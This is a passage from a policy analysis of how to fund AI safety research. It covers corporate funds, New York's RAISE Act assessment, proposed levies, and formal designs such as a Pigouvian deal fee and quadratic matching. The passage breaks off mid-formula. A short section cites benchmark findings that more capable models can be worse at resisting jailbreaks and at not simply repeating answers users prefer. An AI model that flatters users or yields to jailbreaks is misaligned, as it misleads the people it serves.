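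According to Business Today, Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability work within the business, separate from the fund, because it regards that work as both publicly beneficial and commercially valuable. This reasoning makes sense for interpretability, but less so for the areas that Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to study, such as interactions between AI systems. A public benefit fund would be an obvious place to pay for research in those areas.

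If the fund spent 1% of its stake each year on outside safety research, it would give about $700 million a year at the offering price. Among the bulletin's funders, only Coefficient Giving expected to give more in 2026. But the fund would need some independence to pay for research that might embarrass its owner, especially since bad news about Anthropic would also lower the value of the fund's shares.

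Independence inside a corporate group can be fragile. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever overrode the independent board of its ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's. After a dispute over political issues, Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive, having "informed the Independent Board" of the change, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. Anthropic has not yet said who will run its fund, so it could still give outsiders real power over the grants.

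Two smaller Anthropic commitments may do more for safety in the near term. The first is a programme that matches employees' gifts of shares to charity. For staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, the company donates one non-voting share for each share the employee gives. In October it transferred about 28 million shares to match donations made in August, at a cost of $2 billion, according to Protos. How much of that value reaches safety research depends on which charities the employees support.

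Anthropic announced in September that it and the consulting firm Accenture both expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluation by outsiders working inside Anthropic. This money is closer to safety work than anything the fund has promised, but an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and evaluation is only one part of safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

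OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has a much larger share of its company than Anthropic's fund. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That target is far more distant than Anthropic's first milestone, but if OpenAI reaches it, the Foundation can claim the shares without depending on the board's generosity.

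The Foundation is also a separate organisation that appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic owns its fund. However, many of the same people have sat on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI, so the two are less separate in practice than in law.

With the restructuring, the Foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and what it calls AI resilience, or protection against the risks AI creates. It did not say how it would divide the money between them or set a yearly minimum for either. The bulletin's guess of $250 million for the Foundation's AI programme in 2026, not all of it for safety research, is about 0.2% of what the Foundation's stake was worth in October 2025.

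## Levies on frontier developers: New York's law and the proposals

Anthropic's directors can decide how many more shares its fund receives, and the OpenAI Foundation can decide how little of its money goes to safety research. A legislature can remove this discretion by making payment compulsory, as New York has done on a small scale. From 1 January 2027, its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes the largest developers share the cost of a state office that oversees them. The act reserves none of this money for research grants.

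### New York's assessment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, charges "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

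The state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, must assess these developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The act does not define what the shares are proportional to. The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may write rules to define this, but it appears to have published none on the assessment by early December 2026. In September, the state announced that developers would have to register and listed "pay assessments" among their duties, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A later compliance guide, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, advises developers to track assessment payments but gives no amount or formula.

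The choice of base matters a lot because the payers differ so much. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and three invented companies share the bill. A specialist earns $40 billion, all from AI. A conglomerate earns $400 billion, including $20 billion from AI. A newcomer earns $1 billion, all from AI.

| Shares in proportion to | Specialist | Conglomerate | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
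| Total revenue | $1.1 million | $10.9 million | $27,000 |
| AI revenue | $7.9 million | $3.9 million | $197,000 |

The department already divides a similar bill among virtual-currency companies. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, part of each company's charge depends on the value of the currency it holds for customers, and part depends on the number of transactions it carried out in New York the year before. On each measure, the department sorts companies into small, medium and large. It could do the same for AI developers, perhaps using revenue and the number of users in New York, though it isn't required to.

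The amounts developers pay will probably be small. New York's budget includes $10.4 million for putting the act into effect, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report. The money is for computer systems and staff, and it is unclear how much the state will recover from developers. Even if Anthropic had to pay the whole $10.4 million, that would be about 0.03% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

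New York is also funding work closer to safety research, through a new centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, separate from the assessment, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The department could conceivably charge developers for that help as a cost of administering the act, but a general research programme would be much harder to justify as an administrative cost.

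The act has no special procedure for a developer to appeal the amount it is billed. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before penalizing late payment, so a developer could object then, but only after refusing to pay. The developer could also go to court, since New York law generally allows companies to challenge an agency's final decisions.

The penalty for not paying is unclear. After the hearing, DIGIT may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean only the debt itself, in which case a developer that owes $7.2 million loses little by waiting, or a penalty on top of the debt, which would bring the total to $14.4 million. The act's fine of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosure statements, not to late payments. The act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, which is a more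 serious threat, but it is uncertain how the state would enforce this. A spokesperson declined to give The Paypers details even about enforcement against companies that fail to register.

The federal government could also undo the assessment. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Nobody appears to have sued over New York's assessment, which no developer has had to pay yet.

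The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's act among the laws the bill targets. The bill could defeat the assessment without mentioning it, because if Congress removed the duties that DIGIT administers, DIGIT would have few costs left to recover. In November, however, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, so at least part of DIGIT's work could continue under her proposal.

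A bill introduced in New York in late October, the RAISE Act 2.0, would expand DIGIT's duties. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have no product on the market. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their AI research, have state-licensed examiners check their safety practices, and allow DIGIT to limit the computing power they use for training. If the assessment applied to all these companies, the total cost would rise with DIGIT's duties, but more developers would share it.

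### Dividing a known cost or fixing a rate

Suppose three companies have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Dividing a $12 million budget among them in proportion to revenue costs each company the same as a fixed charge of 0.012% of its revenue, until a payer leaves or revenues grow.

| Situation | Largest pays | Middle pays | Smallest pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$12 million divided among payers** | | | | |
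| All three pay | $7.2 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| The largest leaves | – | $9 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| All revenues double | $7.2 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| **Fixed rate of 0.012%** | | | | |
| All three pay | $7.2 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| The largest leaves | – | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
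| All revenues double | $14.4 million | $7.2 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |

If the largest company leaves, the increase in the other two companies' bills is a minor problem at this scale, but it would be a serious one with a research budget of $1 billion. But dividing a cost gives companies a reason to check one another's figures. If the largest company hides $10 billion of its revenue, it saves about $530,000, which the other two have to pay. Under the fixed rate, hiding the same revenue would save it $1.2 million. The fund would lose that money and no rival's bill would change, so a fixed-rate levy needs a stronger auditor.

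The payers also have reason to watch the office's spending, since they cover every extra dollar. That scrutiny is useful when a regulator's work has a definite scope, but for research it could lead to a dispute over every annual budget about how much research the industry needs. A fixed rate suits research better because income grows with the industry, although some of the money may come in before there are enough good projects to fund.

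### The AI Assessment Fund

Outside assessors, who test models and check companies' safety practices, have a different funding problem because the developers they examine are often also their customers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this with the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees.

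Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and consider the amount comparable to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. Five contributors would supply between $50 million and $250 million. A single company at the bottom of the range would pay about as much as the voluntary AI Safety Fund raised from all its founding donors.

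The estimate is probably too high for the rule as worded, because the estimate applies the rate to companies' total capital spending. Large technology companies also buy servers for cloud customers, and some buy warehouses. If half of a company's $100 billion in capital spending was related to general-purpose AI, it would owe $25 million instead of $50 million. The contributors would have to agree on how to count a data centre that trains models at night and serves cloud customers during the day.

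An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, such as experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and would move assessors to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie include these safeguards because payment is only one way an assessor can depend on a developer. Assessors may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to be hired by the one they are examining.

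The proposal fixes a rate and a base in advance, but industry would adopt it voluntarily, so a developer that received a damaging assessment could stop paying. The fund's income would be safer if contributors signed multi-year contracts, or if a government accepted only assessments the fund had commissioned. Koivula and Tlaie published the idea in July 2025, and no developer appears to have adopted it.

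Legislators have meanwhile moved towards compulsory audits that developers pay for themselves. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, and the very largest to also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. To protect independence, the bill would bar a developer and its auditor from having any financial interest in each other, and would require verification organisations to disclose their funding and demonstrate that they are independent of the AI industry. But an auditor that receives most of its income from one developer would still have reason to worry about losing the contract. A pooled fund could remove that worry without changing anything else in the bill.

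Like New York's assessment, the AI Assessment Fund would pay mainly for checking whether developers handle known risks properly. It could support research where assessors need better methods.

### Charges for wider public purposes

The largest proposed charges are meant for purposes other than safety research. In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund in a policy roadmap called *AI for America*. Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, mainly to retrain workers and build infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The roadmap did not specify how much each company would pay.

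Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more specific when he suggested a "token tax" to the news site Axios in May 2025. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earned from people using its model would go to the government for redistribution. At that rate, Anthropic alone would have owed about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than half of what the eleven philanthropic funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expected to give to AI safety in the whole year.

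Neither idea sets money aside for safety research, though a legislature could add a share for it. If 5% of the proceeds of a 3% tax went to research, Anthropic's part would be about $50 million for those nine months. But supporters of retraining and direct payments would compete for the same money, and displaced workers are a larger constituency than alignment researchers.

Despite its name, Amodei's tax is a charge on revenue. A charge on the number of tokens would fall hardest on small, cheap models, which are usually not the ones that worry safety researchers most. Ten cents per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but it would double the price of a model that costs ten cents. If the tax were on training data, a company could reduce what it owed by training on less text of higher quality, or on text that its own models had written, and outsiders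 would find it very hard to check how much it had used.

### Revenue, capital spending or compute

Revenue is the easiest base to collect a levy on, because companies already report it and auditors check it. At a rate of 0.5%, Anthropic would have owed about $82 million for the first half of 2026. It earned about as much from July to September as in the previous six months, so it would have owed roughly another $80 million for the third quarter. A levy based on the previous year's revenue, which New York's act uses for its $500 million threshold, would lag far behind such growth.

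A conglomerate can hide its AI revenue more easily than a company with only one business. If it adds an AI assistant to office software that costs $30 a month, someone has to decide how much of the $30 comes from AI, and the conglomerate will prefer a low figure. A levy on total revenue would avoid that dispute, but it would depend mostly on the group's sales of other products, such as advertisements or groceries.

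Koivula and Tlaie suggest basing the levy on capital spending, which tracks the physical expansion of AI more closely. But developers can rent chips instead of buying them. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a company that buys $10 billion of chips for its own models would owe $5 million. A company that rents the same capacity for $2.5 billion a year over four years might owe nothing, because accountants can treat rent as an ordinary expense. The levy could therefore miss much of what Anthropic spends on computing. The cloud company that owns the chips might have to pay instead, if its spending counted as AI development.

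Training compute, measured in operations, is closest to what legislators are worried about. New York's act and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model by a figure of 10^26 operations. But a levy on compute requires much more precise measurement than a threshold. A regulator can be fairly confident that a huge training run exceeded 10^26 operations without knowing whether it used three or five times as many. If the charge were $1 million per 10^26 operations, the company would have to report the exact number of operations, and few outsiders could check it.

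Under a charge per operation, a developer's bill would also grow quickly. If the developer doubled its compute every six months, as Gan's model assumes, its bill would quadruple in a year, even if its spending rose much more slowly because chips were getting cheaper per operation. Legislators would have to keep lowering the rate, and each revision would give developers a new chance to bargain.

The FRONTIER Act already contains a better base for a levy. It defines "AI-related development expenditures" as everything a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, whether it records the amounts as investments or expenses. The definition therefore treats buying and renting chips largely alike. It also appears to include researchers' salaries, which Casper and colleagues would leave out. The bill uses the measure only to sort companies into tiers, and the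 summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no levy.

The bill's top tier consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Roughly five companies qualify, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a forum post on the bill. If each spent only the minimum, the five would spend about $17 billion a year in total, so a 1% charge would raise at least $167 million a year. The yield would probably be considerably higher, since the largest developers spend far more than the minimum. Averaging over three years would smooth out the effect of a single expensive training run.

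Development spending has drawbacks as the base for a levy. It includes security and evaluation, so a developer that improved its safety testing would pay slightly more. The definition seems to exclude the cost of running a model for customers, which would give companies a reason to classify shared computing as serving customers. If Anthropic reclassified enough computing to raise paying customers' share of its compute spending from 27% (Gan's upper limit for early 2026) to 40%, the chargeable part would shrink by nearly a fifth.

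The choice of base most affects developers of open models, which publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that others can run it. Suppose such a developer spends $2 billion on development and earns $100 million, while hosting companies earn $1 billion by running its model for customers. A 1% charge would raise $1 million if applied to the developer's revenue and $20 million if applied to its development spending. The hosting companies would owe nothing under a definition like New York's, because they did not train the model.

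People disagree about whether developers of open models should pay less. Open developers let anyone study their models' internal workings, which closed companies do not. But they cannot withdraw a model after someone discovers a dangerous ability in it. A legislature that wanted to favour open models would do better to give them an explicit discount than to base the levy on revenue and discount them by accident.

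A revenue base also spares a young company with large investments and no sales until it can afford to pay, whereas a spending base takes some of the money it raised to train its first model. An exemption for the first $1 billion of development spending would protect most small developers under either approach. Development spending above such an exemption looks like the best of these bases for a research levy, because it is hard to avoid by renting and does not depend on how a company makes its money. Revenue is a good enough base for funding an office that costs $10 million a year.

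### Charging by risk

All these bases measure how big a developer is. A levy could instead charge more to developers that create more danger. The most developed suggestion for measuring that danger comes from a liability proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). Under the proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as compute, the number of parameters in a company's models (the values that training adjusts), and revenue from AI products.

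The same formula could set each developer's share of a research budget long before any catastrophe. If a company had 50% of the industry's compute, 40% of its parameters and 60% of its AI revenue, and the formula weighted the three equally, the company would pay half the budget.

Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, so that each has a reason to reduce its own risk. But the three suggested inputs mainly measure size. A careful company and a reckless one with the same compute, parameters and revenue would pay the same amount, and either could lower its bill only by shrinking. Parameter count is an especially doubtful choice because, as Friedman warns, a rule based on a fixed number of parameters may miss new designs that become dangerous at a smaller scale.

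A formula that rewarded caution would need evidence of how a company behaves. Suppose two companies of equal size share a $12 million budget, and an independent auditor gives the careful one a factor of 0.8 and the reckless one 1.2. They would pay $4.8 million and $7.2 million instead of $6 million each. The careful company's $1.2 million saving is fairly small compared with what a developer might gain by releasing a model a month earlier, so the levy would have to be much larger to change anyone's behaviour.

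Friedman models the formula on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to financial and risk measures. The agency can check its formula against a long record of bank failures. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the choice of factors would rest on judgment, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby whoever set them.

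Basing a levy on reported incidents would also give developers a reason not to report them. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to report a critical safety incident. If reporting an incident raised the developer's levy by $2 million, not reporting it would be cheaper, even if the state was certain to find out. Audit results are a safer basis for the levy, provided that the developer does not choose the auditor.

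### Objections

Developers may pass a levy on to their customers, and how much they can pass on depends on its design. A fixed sum does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a company little reason to raise its prices. A 1% charge on revenue takes a cent from each additional dollar, and competing developers that all face the charge could probably recover much of it from customers. A $100 subscription would then cost up to $1 more. This is a real cost, but it is hardly unfair that people who use AI should help pay for making it safe, particularly if the alternative is to charge taxpayers who may not use it at all.

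A developer can't avoid New York's law by moving its headquarters, because the act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. It would have to withdraw from New York altogether, which no large developer is likely to do over a share of $10 million. Relocation would be a much stronger objection to a state levy on local capital spending, because companies can choose where to put data centres. Such a levy would raise particularly little in New York, where Governor Hochul ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large data centres in July (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

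A national levy is harder to avoid than a state one, but a developer could still avoid it by training its models abroad. The government could prevent this by charging every developer that sells in the country, wherever it trains. This works well for a levy on revenue from domestic customers, but less well for one on development spending, because the government would need foreign companies' accounts and a rule for deciding how much of their spending to count. A reasonable rule would count spending in proportion to the country's share of the company's sales. Foreign developers that publish open models without selling anything would still avoid the levy.

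Levies can also strengthen the largest companies if every developer pays a similar amount. Splitting New York's $10.4 million equally among eight developers would cost each $1.3 million, or 0.26% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Dividing the total in proportion to revenue largely avoids this. If a company earning $600 million joined the three companies in the $12 million example, it would owe only about $72,000. Other compliance costs, such as audits and quarterly reports, are likely to burden a small developer more than the assessment does.

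High thresholds protect small developers, but they could also exempt some developers of dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could raise the spending and compute thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheap to train, their developers might stay below the thresholds, and a levy built on the same tiers would charge only the older, larger companies, which could fairly complain. A legislature could address this by requiring a review of the thresholds every two years and allowing them to go up or down.

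For researchers, the most serious objection is that a government may spend the money on something else. New York's assessment is limited to the department's cost of administering the act, but a research levy has no such limit because more research is always possible. A finance ministry short of money would have reason to divert a fund that collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The law can make this harder by requiring that the proceeds go directly to an independent foundation, and that the foundation publish what it receives and grants.

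A government can cut its own contribution even if a foundation spends every dollar it receives on research. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI safety research and a levy brings in another $80 million. If the government then cuts its own spending to $40 million, total funding rises by only $20 million, and the developers have in effect paid $60 million towards the general budget. A law could require the government to maintain its earlier spending as a condition of collecting the levy, but a later legislature could repeal that condition or the levy itself.

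## Two formal designs: a fee on deals between developers, and public matching

A legislature has to pass a levy, and a later legislature can divert the money. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes raising money from voluntary deals instead. An intermediary would arrange deals in which developers share compute, data and technical discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the fees on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes keeping payment compulsory but letting developers' own gifts determine which research the government supports.

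Nobody appears to have tried either design. Trout's appears in a short workshop paper. Kapelko's appears in a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed and contains proofs but no data.

### Why danger may not slow a race

Kapelko builds on Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of two developers racing to deploy an extremely capable AI system. V is what the system is worth if it works safely, and π is the chance that it does. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each developer D. The second developer gets only a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

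first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose V is $30 billion, π is 80%, I is $10 billion, D is $100 billion and S is 10%. The first developer expects to lose $8.4 billion and the second $17.6 billion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first. The risk of catastrophe costs each developer $20 billion whether it goes first or second, so it doesn't affect that choice.

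Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from $15.6 billion to $41.7 billion. If D doubles, the lower end stays the same and the upper end rises to $69.4 billion, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. This result depends on the race already being under way. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and the prospect of a bad enough outcome can keep them cooperating.

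Tan's remedies are legal liability and sharing the winner's prize, for instance through a windfall clause. Kapelko objects that both need an authority with the power to enforce them, and none exists worldwide. The proposed fund would instead pay for enough research to close the region. In the example, that means reducing the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 1.25%.

### Joining, paying and going around the intermediary

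Suppose a deal would make each developer's system 5% more valuable, a joint gain of $3 billion. To arrange it themselves, the developers would have to find complementary assets, agree on who owns the results, write a contract without revealing secrets, and check compliance. If that costs $4 billion, they won't make the deal. Kapelko assumes that a specialised intermediary could arrange it for almost nothing. Both developers would then join as long as the total fee was below the $3 billion gain.

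The evidence for such high costs is weak. Kapelko cites Felstead's article on collaboration between AI companies as an empirical estimate, but the article is mainly an analysis of competition law. If antitrust risk is what stops developers from collaborating, an intermediary that arranges for rivals to pool compute and discoveries would face the same risk.

Without a fee, these deals would be harmful. They bring deployment forward and leave less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra expected harm, following the economist Arthur Pigou's principle for taxing activities that hurt others:

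fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment and λ is how fast that research makes deployment safer, so π = 1 − e^(−λτ). The deal multiplies the systems' value by k, and μ is their yearly growth rate without the deal. With four years of research, λ at 0.4 and growth of 40% a year, a 5% gain brings deployment forward by three months. That raises the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, which makes the fee $2 billion. Each developer pays half and still gains $0.5 billion.

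The deal is worth the fee in this example only because the assumed cost of a catastrophe is so low. If a catastrophe cost each developer $200 billion, the fee would be $4 billion, and no developer would pay that to gain $3 billion. A larger deal wouldn't help, since the gain and the harm both grow in proportion to k − 1. With these growth and safety figures, the deal is worth the fee only if the developers' average value exceeds about a fifth of D. For companies worth $1.4 trillion each, like Anthropic at its listing, a catastrophe would have to cost less than about $7 trillion, or 6% of one year's world output.

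Tan has far worse outcomes in mind, including human extinction. The correct fee would then stop every deal. Pigou's principle supports that result, because the deals would do more harm than good, but the fund would receive nothing. The whole scheme depends on Kapelko's assumption that the gain to large companies far exceeds "any reasonable fee".

Once the intermediary has introduced two developers, they could make their next deal directly and save $1 billion each. Kapelko would exclude them from all later deals. Let n be the number of deals a developer can expect each year, and γ the value today of a dollar next year. Bypassing does not pay if

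half the fee < n × (gain per developer − half the fee) × γ/(1 − γ)

If a developer makes one deal a year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents (γ = 0.9), bypassing the intermediary saves it $1 billion but loses it future deals worth $4.5 billion. It would prefer to bypass the intermediary only if it valued next year's dollar at less than 67 cents. Kapelko expects violations to be easy to spot because there are few developers, and compares the developers with New York's diamond dealers and the medieval Maghribi merchants, who policed their own members.

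However, the condition assumes that an excluded developer loses all the gains from cooperation. Two developers that have learned to work together could keep making deals after being excluded, and each would keep up to $1.5 billion per deal instead of $0.5 billion. Exclusion would hurt them only if they also wanted deals with other developers and those developers refused. The intermediary would also lose fees by excluding them, so it might prefer to forgive them.

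### From money to safety

In Kapelko's model, the speed of safety learning rises in direct proportion to the money in the fund:

λ(t) = λ₀ + αR(t)

R is the total collected so far, and α is how much learning each dollar buys. Kapelko proves that the suicide region closes within a finite time if deals keep coming and enough of the money goes to real safety work. For a fund that starts with little safety research behind it, doubling the income shortens the wait by a factor of only 1.4, for example from ten years to seven.

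The fund also has to finish before the leading developer's system becomes valuable enough to deploy, so the scheme must start well before then. Kapelko leaves open what happens if a sudden breakthrough brings deployment forward.

Kapelko also makes the untested assumption that learning increases linearly with money. Gan's model of compute shares, by contrast, has diminishing returns to dedicated safety compute. If returns to money diminish in the same way, the wait would be longer than Kapelko calculates.

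### When a larger fund does not help

Kapelko's most useful result is about research that makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Suppose safety research must gain 6 points a year to stay ahead of the leading developer. Each $1 billion that improves only safety adds 3 points, while each $1 billion that ends up advancing capabilities speeds up the race and raises the target by 2 points.

| Share of the fund that advances capabilities | Yearly spending needed |
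|---|---|
| 0% | More than $2 billion |
| 20% | More than $3 billion |
| 40% | More than $6 billion |
| 50% | More than $12 billion |
| 60% or more | No amount is enough |

At 60%, every extra billion adds 1.2 points of safety and raises the target by the same amount. The real critical share is unknown. In the model, the critical share is lower when more safety work remains, when deployment is closer, or when leaked money speeds up capabilities more.

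In a stricter version of the model, safety accumulates year by year, and even a small leak is a problem. Quadrupling a very large fund halves the time the research needs but can cut the time until the leader deploys to a quarter, so beyond some size, more money makes matters worse. The fund's managers would therefore have to control what they pay for, because they couldn't make up for bad choices by spending more.

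Gan also finds that this overlap matters a great deal. If safety compute also advances capabilities, a given safety share delays AI progress less and customers lose less, so a regulator that knew this would require more safety research. In Gan's main case, knowing whether the overlap exists would eliminate the worst loss from committing early, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. The two models imply different responses to the overlap, but measuring it would be valuable in both.

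### Measuring the overlap

Kapelko would fund only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a published limit. The measure comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on twelve standard tests, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety tests followed it. Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of recognising moral considerations and 0.81 for one on avoiding common misconceptions. More capable models tended to do worse at resisting jailbreaks written by people (−0.31) and at not just repeating the answer a user prefers (−0.67).

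Later work shows that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination to behave unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. In *HearsayBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. These results strengthen the case for paying for safety research separately, but they don't show that safety research leaves capabilities unchanged.

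The correlations can also be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy on all the records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. For the first nine models they tested, the correlation for safe records had been 0.85. So a grant-maker could accept or reject the same project depending on which score and which models it used.

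Even a stable correlation would be the wrong quantity for Kapelko's limit. Ren and colleagues compare finished models, whereas the limit requires an estimate of a grant's effect before the research is done. A correlation of 0.81 does not mean that 81% of a grant advances capabilities. Kapelko also expects their study to provide the average capability gain per dollar of interpretability research, but they did not measure this and excluded interpretability because it lacked well-established benchmarks.

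Kapelko replies that a poor filter would do no worse than today's philanthropists, who fund research without measuring its effect on capabilities. This might be true of the grants alone, but philanthropists do not raise their money by arranging deals that speed up AI development. A fair comparison has to include the harm from those deals.

### Pricing each deal or fixing a rate

Calculating the fee separately for each deal would bring back the case-by-case negotiation that an advance rule should avoid. The developers know best how much they gain from a deal, and they would have reason to understate it. They could also dispute the growth rate, the speed of safety research and the cost of a catastrophe. Raising D from $100 billion to $150 billion would increase the fee in the example from $2 billion to $3 billion and eliminate the developers' gain. Kapelko acknowledges having no standard way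 to estimate these quantities and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon.

The intermediary's members would settle such disputes by vote and could delegate their votes to experts. They would also vote on grants and on admitting new members. The companies that pay the fee would therefore help set it and choose the research. Kapelko relies on the publication of every decision and payment to keep them honest.

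A fixed rate would avoid most of these arguments but set the wrong fee for some deals. Suppose the intermediary takes half of every joint gain. The table shows three deals that each make the developers' systems 5% more valuable.

| Value of each developer's system | Joint gain | Extra expected harm | Fee at 50% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.75 billion |
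| $30 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $60 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

The smallest deal does more harm than good but goes ahead anyway. The fee on the largest is $1 billion more than the harm the deal causes, which is a less serious mistake because the deal still happens and the extra money goes to research.

Another weakness of a fee that follows the formula is that the fund's income eventually falls as research makes deployment safer and reduces the expected harm from each deal. Kapelko notes that fixing the fee would maintain the income but lead to some overfunding later. Faster AI progress also lowers the calculated fee, which would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion if growth doubled from 40% to 80% a year. The formula does not include the companies' value, although Kapelko argues that the fee would keep pace because it grows with that value.

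The best compromise is probably a published rate that the intermediary revises annually. Developers would then argue about it once a year instead of at every deal, and a wrong estimate would last at most a year.

### Matching what developers give

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer above a certain compute threshold would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends using some of the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research.

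The matching formula is quadratic financing, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, designed for sponsors that want to support public goods but don't know which ones to choose. If developers give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Four gifts of $1 million yield $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, while a single gift of $4 million gets no match. The formula rewards wide support, and even a small second gift can add far more than its own value. If one developer has given $1 million and another adds $10,000, the project receives $1.21 million.

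This can overcome free riding. In the earlier example, each of four developers got back 40 cents for every dollar of research, whoever paid for it. Ordinary one-to-one matching would raise a giver's return to 80 cents, which is still a loss. Under quadratic financing, once all four have given equally, another dollar from any of them brings in about $3 from the government, and the resulting $4 of research is worth $1.60 to the giver.

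The formula also tells developers when to stop. Let v be what one more dollar for the project is worth to a particular developer. It keeps giving until

v × (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)/√c = 1

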